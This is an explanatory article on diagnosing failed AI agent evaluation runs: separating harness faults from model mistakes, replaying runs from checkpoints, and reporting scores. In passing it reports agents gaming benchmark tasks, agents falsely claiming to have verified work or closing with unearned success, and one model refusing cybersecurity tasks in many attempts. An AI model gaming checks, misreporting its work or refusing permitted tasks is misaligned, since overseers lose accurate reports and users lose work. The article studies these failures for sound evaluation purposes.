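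Tight time limits also test how well agents keep to time, at least when they know the limit. GPT-6 Astra kept to a requested time much better than Fable 5.1 in Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's experiments. On a benchmark with short limits, that difference could affect their scores even if both models were equally good at the tasks.

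## Telling a tool fault from a model's failure

A failed check shows that the final state is wrong, but not whether the model, the harness or the task caused the failure. To find out, an evaluator has to read the trajectory, identify the event that made the run fail, and test that diagnosis by repairing the fault and rerunning the agent.

### Finding the decisive event

Take the settings file from the earlier example, in which the user wants to raise the server's timeout but not the database's. Suppose the final check finds that both have changed, so the run fails. The evaluator works backwards to the last point at which the file was still correct. These are the calls that deserve a look:

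| Call | What the record shows | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | `grep` returns 1 and prints nothing | The search found no match |
| 9 | The test suite returns 1 | The agent ran the tests before its fix, so they failed as expected |
| 13 | An installation returns 1 | The network failed, and a second attempt worked |
| 17 | A script returns 137 | The kernel killed it, probably for using too much memory, and the agent reran it on less data |
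| 22 | The edit tool reports success | The tool changed two lines instead of one |

Counting non-zero statuses would give four errors and miss the edit that ruined the run. The statuses at calls 4 and 9 are normal results. Calls 13 and 17 are real errors (status 137 is 128 plus 9, the SIGKILL signal number), but the agent recovered from both. To catch a fault like the one at call 22, the evaluator needs a record of file changes as well as the tool's messages.

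Most errors in a run are minor. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) used 31 coding runs in which annotators had marked 239 errors, nearly eight per run, and rated only 26 high-impact.

Comparing agents can also help, because a task that every agent fails in the same way may be broken. *Beyond Final Code* (2025) found three SWE-bench tasks that all eight agents failed for the same reason. In one, every agent's code passed all the tests, but the benchmark marked the task unresolved.

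The agent's own explanation is weaker evidence. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) reviewed 45 failures, 35 of which ended with a final report. In all 35 reports, the agent claimed to have verified every requirement. In three cases, the agent noticed a discrepancy but blamed something other than the work itself, such as a defect in its own test program.

### METR's three classes

In the settings example, the model's request was ambiguous and the tool applied it too broadly, so both were at fault. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do, avoids this problem by classifying mistakes according to how hard they are to fix.

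- A real failure suggests a limit of the model's ability, such as misunderstanding a technical concept.
- A spurious failure looks easy to fix in a way that would help on all kinds of tasks. The edit tool's behaviour belongs here, since rejecting ambiguous matches is useful almost everywhere.
- A tradeoff failure has a fix that suits this task but may hurt others. Telling an agent to check every step, for example, could make it run out of tokens on a long task.

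Most tool faults cause spurious failures, but so do many bad habits of models, such as submitting an answer without checking it. A high share of spurious failures therefore doesn't mean that the tools were at fault.

METR's review of GPT-4o in 2024 is a good example. METR had trained annotators find the most important mistake in each of 152 failed runs, and classified 78 as spurious, 68 as real and 6 as tradeoffs. The five most common types of mistake were:

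| Type of mistake | Runs |
|---|---|
| Bad reasoning | 43 |
| Bad plan | 25 |
| Submitting an answer too early | 18 |
| Bad code | 15 |
| Misreading a result | 12 |

These are all mistakes by the model, and they make up 113 of the 152. Clearer tool results might have prevented some of the 12 misreadings, but tool faults can't explain most of the failures. METR also describes tool errors that did no obvious harm. In one run, GPT-4o sent a shell command to the Python tool, got its own text back and carried on.

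METR then tried to repair one type of mistake, in which GPT-4o jumped to a conclusion that its earlier reasoning didn't support. For 10 failed runs, METR rewound the environment to that point, sampled new actions until one didn't contain the mistake, and let the run continue. Four of the 10 succeeded. Of the six that failed, three got stuck repeating the same action.

This is some evidence that the mistake mattered, but METR chose tasks where spurious failures were likely. It also reported no comparison with runs that it rewound but did not repair, so some of the four might have passed only because they got another chance. GPT-4o is also far behind current models, so the shares are mainly of historical interest.

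### How evaluators review transcripts now

In January 2026, METR (2026) moved its evaluations to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK government's AI Security Institute. It also revised the definitions of 40 tasks and removed 15, generally because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors or agents could easily game the task. Kirgis and colleagues cite a scoring bug in METR's tasks that understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%.

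In a case study, the UK AI Security Institute examined 6,390 transcripts from nine models on 71 cybersecurity tasks. Its researchers first read a sample of failed attempts on ten tasks. They then measured the transcripts' length and which tools the models used, and finally searched for specific behaviours with keywords and a language model.

One model refused to work in at least 30% of its attempts. It often typed the refusal into the tool for submitting answers, which it called about 60,000 times in 710 attempts. Errors in reading the models' tool calls were negligible, though an evaluator who saw only the rejected submissions might have suspected a broken tool. The score counted the refusals as failures, so it couldn't show whether the model could solve those tasks.

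The UK AI Security Institute and the company Meridian Labs have since built Inspect Scout, an open-source program for searching transcripts. In October 2026 the institute introduced Transect, which helps evaluators decide what to investigate and check their interpretation against the transcript. NIST, the US standards agency, contributed to a paper with the institute on building and validating transcript searches.

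In their May 2026 paper, Kirgis and colleagues recommend four steps for analysing logs. The evaluator decides which claim to test, confirms that the logs contain everything needed, writes a labelling rule and checks it against human labels, and then compares how often the label appears in failed and successful runs.

They applied this to τ-Bench Airline, a set of 50 simulated customer-service tasks, and found defects in 25 of them. Excluding those tasks raised the average share of tasks that a model solved in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%. The excluded tasks must have averaged about 1.6%, and removing tasks that nearly every model fails always raises the average. The manual review of each task is therefore stronger evidence of the defects than the higher score.

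Language models were useful for finding candidates but flagged too many benchmark tasks as defective. GPT-5 flagged 35, and the human reviewers agreed on 23. It missed only two of the tasks the reviewers had identified.

### Where "upwards of 50%" comes from

Kirgis and colleagues also write that tool-use errors account for "upwards of 50%" of failed tasks in many evaluations, and they list these errors among the barriers that make scores understate a model's ability. The two papers they cite both mainly counted the agent's own misuse of tools.

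Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine benchmarks and had GPT-5 search 1,634 of the transcripts for particular behaviours. The rule for a tool-use failure differed by benchmark:

| Benchmark | What counted as a tool-use failure | Share of failed runs | Share of successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench (web research) | Repeating a failed action without changing it | 32.1% | 24.5% |
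| SciCode (scientific programming) | Any error in calling a tool | 97.7% | 100% |
| CORE-Bench (reproducing research) | Improper use of a provided tool | 89.7% | 83.9% |

On two of the benchmarks, well over half of the failed runs contained a tool-use failure, but so did nearly all the successful ones. On SciCode, where success meant passing at least one part of a task, tool-use failures were slightly more common in successful runs. These figures can't show that tool-use failures account for the failed runs. Kapoor and colleagues report human checks of three of their labelling rules, none of which concerned tool use.

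They separately counted environmental barriers, such as crashed browsers, missing packages and rate limits. These are closer to tool faults and more strongly linked with failure. Barriers appeared in 40.3% of failed runs and 10.6% of successful ones on CORE-Bench, and the corresponding figures on SciCode were 43.8% and 28.0%. The gap on AssistantBench was much larger, 56.4% against 2.3%, but the rule there flagged only runs without a final answer, so a link with failure was almost guaranteed.

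*SWE-Bench Pro* used GPT-5 to give each failed run a single label. The label "tool-use" meant that the agent had used its tools incorrectly.

| Model | Failed runs | Labelled tool-use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 541 | 380 | 70% |
| Qwen3 32B | 643 | 267 | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 712 | 280 | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 789 | 220 | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 689 | 121 | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 533 | 26 | 5% |

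Only GPT-5's share is above 50%, and it solved more tasks than the other five models under the same limits. The limits may explain part of its high share. Runs stopped after 50 turns or $2, but the results label runs that ended without a submission only as tool use, long context or loops. Some runs that simply reached a limit may therefore have been labeled as tool use. The counts also contain an unexplained error, since GPT-4o has 789 failures on 731 tasks.

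*SWE-Bench Pro* supports its method by citing *SWE-agent* (2024), which found that automated labels agreed with human ones 87% of the time. *SWE-agent* had GPT-4o classify 248 failed runs, using different categories from those in *SWE-Bench Pro*. Failure to recover from a badly formed edit accounted for 23.4% of those runs.

The two papers therefore support the narrower claim that agents often misuse tools in runs that fail. For one model in one evaluation, GPT-5, acting as a judge, labeled tool misuse the main problem in most failures.

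### Planning failures in LongCLI-Bench

A manual review of newer agents points to other causes. In *LongCLI-Bench*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 20 long programming tasks that take an expert more than 1,000 minutes on average. The best pass rate was 16.7%. They read 50 failed runs, mostly by Codex and Claude Code, and concluded that poor planning and lost consistency were the main causes. Agents reran the same failing command after superficial changes, forgot earlier constraints, and broke features that had worked before.

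Feng and colleagues don't report how many runs fell into each category, but they did test how much planning matters. A human-written plan raised Claude Opus 4.6's pass rate from 16.7% to 58.3% and GPT-5.3-Codex's from 15.0% to 41.7%. Letting the agents try again with feedback from the tests worked almost as well (55.0% and 40.0%), so a better plan is only one way to prevent these failures.

The choice of tasks also matters. Feng and colleagues started with about 1,000 candidate tasks and removed those Codex could already do, which left tasks where planning is especially hard. Tool faults may cause a larger share of failures on easier tasks, where the model would otherwise have succeeded.

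Some of the 50 failures involved both kinds of cause. Agents sometimes blamed their code for a problem in the environment and then made edits that couldn't help. The environment caused the initial problem, but a better diagnosis might have resolved it. A review that allows only one label per run can't record both causes.

### Replaying a run from a checkpoint

An error in a failed run may not have caused the failure, because the agent may have recovered from it or would have failed anyway. Hard tasks fail more often and also take more calls, so their runs are more likely to include an error. If each call has a 2% chance of an error, a run of 20 calls has a 33% chance of at least one, and a run of 100 calls has an 87% chance. Errors would therefore be more common in failed runs even if they never caused a failure.

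Kirgis and colleagues warn against making causal claims without an experiment. Kapoor and colleagues give the same warning about their own data. They say the experiment would require saving the agent and its environment at the point of failure, correcting the error and continuing the run, which they couldn't afford to do.

For the settings file, the evaluator would save the state after the model has requested the edit but before the tool carries it out. The evaluator then continues the run many times with the original tool and many times with one that rejects ambiguous matches. The effect of the fault from that point is

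Δ = P(pass | repaired tool) − P(pass | original tool).

Suppose 17 of 20 runs pass with the repaired tool and 5 of 20 pass with the original. In those 5, the agent happened to reopen the file and notice the second change. Then Δ is 60 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 35 to 85, which is strong evidence that the edit tool caused most of the failures. If the evaluator instead repaired the network error at call 13, and 6 of 20 runs passed with the repair and 5 of 20 without it, there would be no sign that the error mattered.

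The evaluator needs runs with the original tool because agents behave differently each time. Without them, the evaluator would credit the repair with all 17 passes, including those that would have happened anyway. METR's patching experiment lacked this comparison, but the geochemistry experiment in *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* included it by continuing each run under both conditions.

A checkpoint has to include the conversation, files, running processes and remaining time, which is difficult if the agent has used outside services. An easier option is to rerun the whole task several times with the fault and several times with it repaired. This measures the fault's effect on the score but needs more runs, because some won't reach the fault.

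### When the agent claims success

If the agent in a failed run claimed success, the evaluator should compare that claim with the tool results the agent had received. In many of TRIPWIRE's false successes under closed input, a tool result with status 0 may have misled the agent. If the log shows a failing test just before the claim, the mistake is the model's.

A benchmark's final check can reveal false successes, but ordinary use may have no such check. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) therefore tests whether the records alone are enough to detect them. It uses 9,876 runs on tau2-bench, another set of simulated customer-service tasks. A labelling rule based on the agent's closing message classified 616 of the 1,730 failures as false successes. Human labels agreed with the rule in 91.5% of a sample.

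Language models that read the transcripts were poor at finding false successes. Advani measured this with AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and none of the five models he tried exceeded 0.65. The models tended to treat confident closing messages as evidence of success. A simple classifier based on words and word pairs reached 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen.

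If about 70 of 1,000 runs were false successes, the classifier could catch about 50 of them by flagging 100 runs. The other 50 flags would be false alarms, so a person would still have to check every flagged run. The classifier also performed worse outside the domain it was trained on. Its AUROC fell to 0.67 when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse.

Advani reports that the best language model found only 13% of false successes, compared with 72% for the classifier at the same flag rate. This comparison looks unfair because the language model's figures fit a sample in which nearly half the runs were false successes. Flagging a tenth of those runs could find at most about a fifth of the false successes. AUROC doesn't depend on the proportion of false successes, so it is stronger evidence that the classifier performed better.

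Models may be better at checking an agent's claims when they see the final state instead of the agent's account of it. In *RUIBench* (2026), where coding agents control robots, a fresh model saw only the last camera images the agent had received. It recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. These figures don't measure how often it would have rejected a true claim. For shell work, the equivalent would be giving the reviewing model the changed files and the results of a new test run.

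### Which runs count

After sorting the failures, the evaluator has to decide what to do with runs that ended in infrastructure errors. Suppose an agent attempts Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks five times each, for 445 runs. It passes 290, fails 129 and loses 26 to infrastructure errors. The score is

290 / 445 = 65.2%

if the errors count as failures, and

290 / 419 = 69.2%

if the evaluator drops them.

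Dropping the errors assumes that the lost runs would have passed as often as the others, which would mean 18 of the 26. That is reasonable if a power cut stopped runs at random. But the resulting score is biased if errors are more common on hard tasks or depend on what the agent does, as they did in Anthropic's resource experiment. If only 20% of the lost runs would have passed, the score without errors would have been about 66.3%, much closer to the lower figure.

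If an agent tends to run out of memory on tasks it can't solve, dropping the crashed runs inflates its score by removing failures. Counting crashed runs as failures unfairly lowers the score when the evaluator's machines caused the crash.

The size of the bias depends on how many runs are missing. METR dropped fewer than 3% of its GPT-4o runs for reasons unrelated to the agent. If the score is 65%, dropping 3% of runs can raise it by only about 2 points. But if all attempts at one task are missing, the task disappears from the average, so evaluators should also check how the errors are spread across tasks.

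It is usually best to repeat every run that ended in an infrastructure error, under a rule fixed in advance. Suppose that of the 26 reruns, 15 pass, 9 fail and 2 crash again. If the two crashes count as failures, the score is 305 / 445 = 68.5%. The evaluator shouldn't also rerun ordinary failures that contain a tool error. If 20% of the 129 failures passed on a second attempt, the score would rise by almost 6 points, even if the tool errors had done no harm.

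### What an evaluation report should state

A reader needs enough detail to judge whether the harness could have affected the score. For the example above, the entries might look like this:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model and harness | Exact model name, provider and dates of the runs; Codex CLI 0.160.1 with default tools |
| Input connection | Closed standard input, with a pseudo-terminal when the model requests one |
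| Time limits | Eight hours per task; commands return after 10 seconds unless the model sets another wait |
| Resources | Guaranteed memory and processor cores, and the ceiling for each |
| Truncation | First and last 15,000 characters of each result, with a notice and the full output in a file |
| Infrastructure errors | 26 of 445 runs, listed by task and cause |
| Reruns | One for each infrastructure error; 15 passed, 9 failed and 2 crashed again |
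| Score | 68.5% after reruns; 65.2% with the original errors as failures |

The dates matter because a model's name doesn't always identify which version ran. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replaced a model's weights without notice while keeping the name.

If the report also counts tool errors, it should define them and give separate figures for failed and successful runs. It should list context overflows separately and state the size of the context window.

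Publishing the logs lets others check the classification. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $1,000 on one customer-service agent before log analysis showed that its prompt contained examples from the test set. The agent came from the benchmark's official repository, and they hadn't found the leak from the scores alone. When logs contain private data or test answers, Kirgis and colleagues recommend removing the sensitive parts and giving independent evaluators controlled access.
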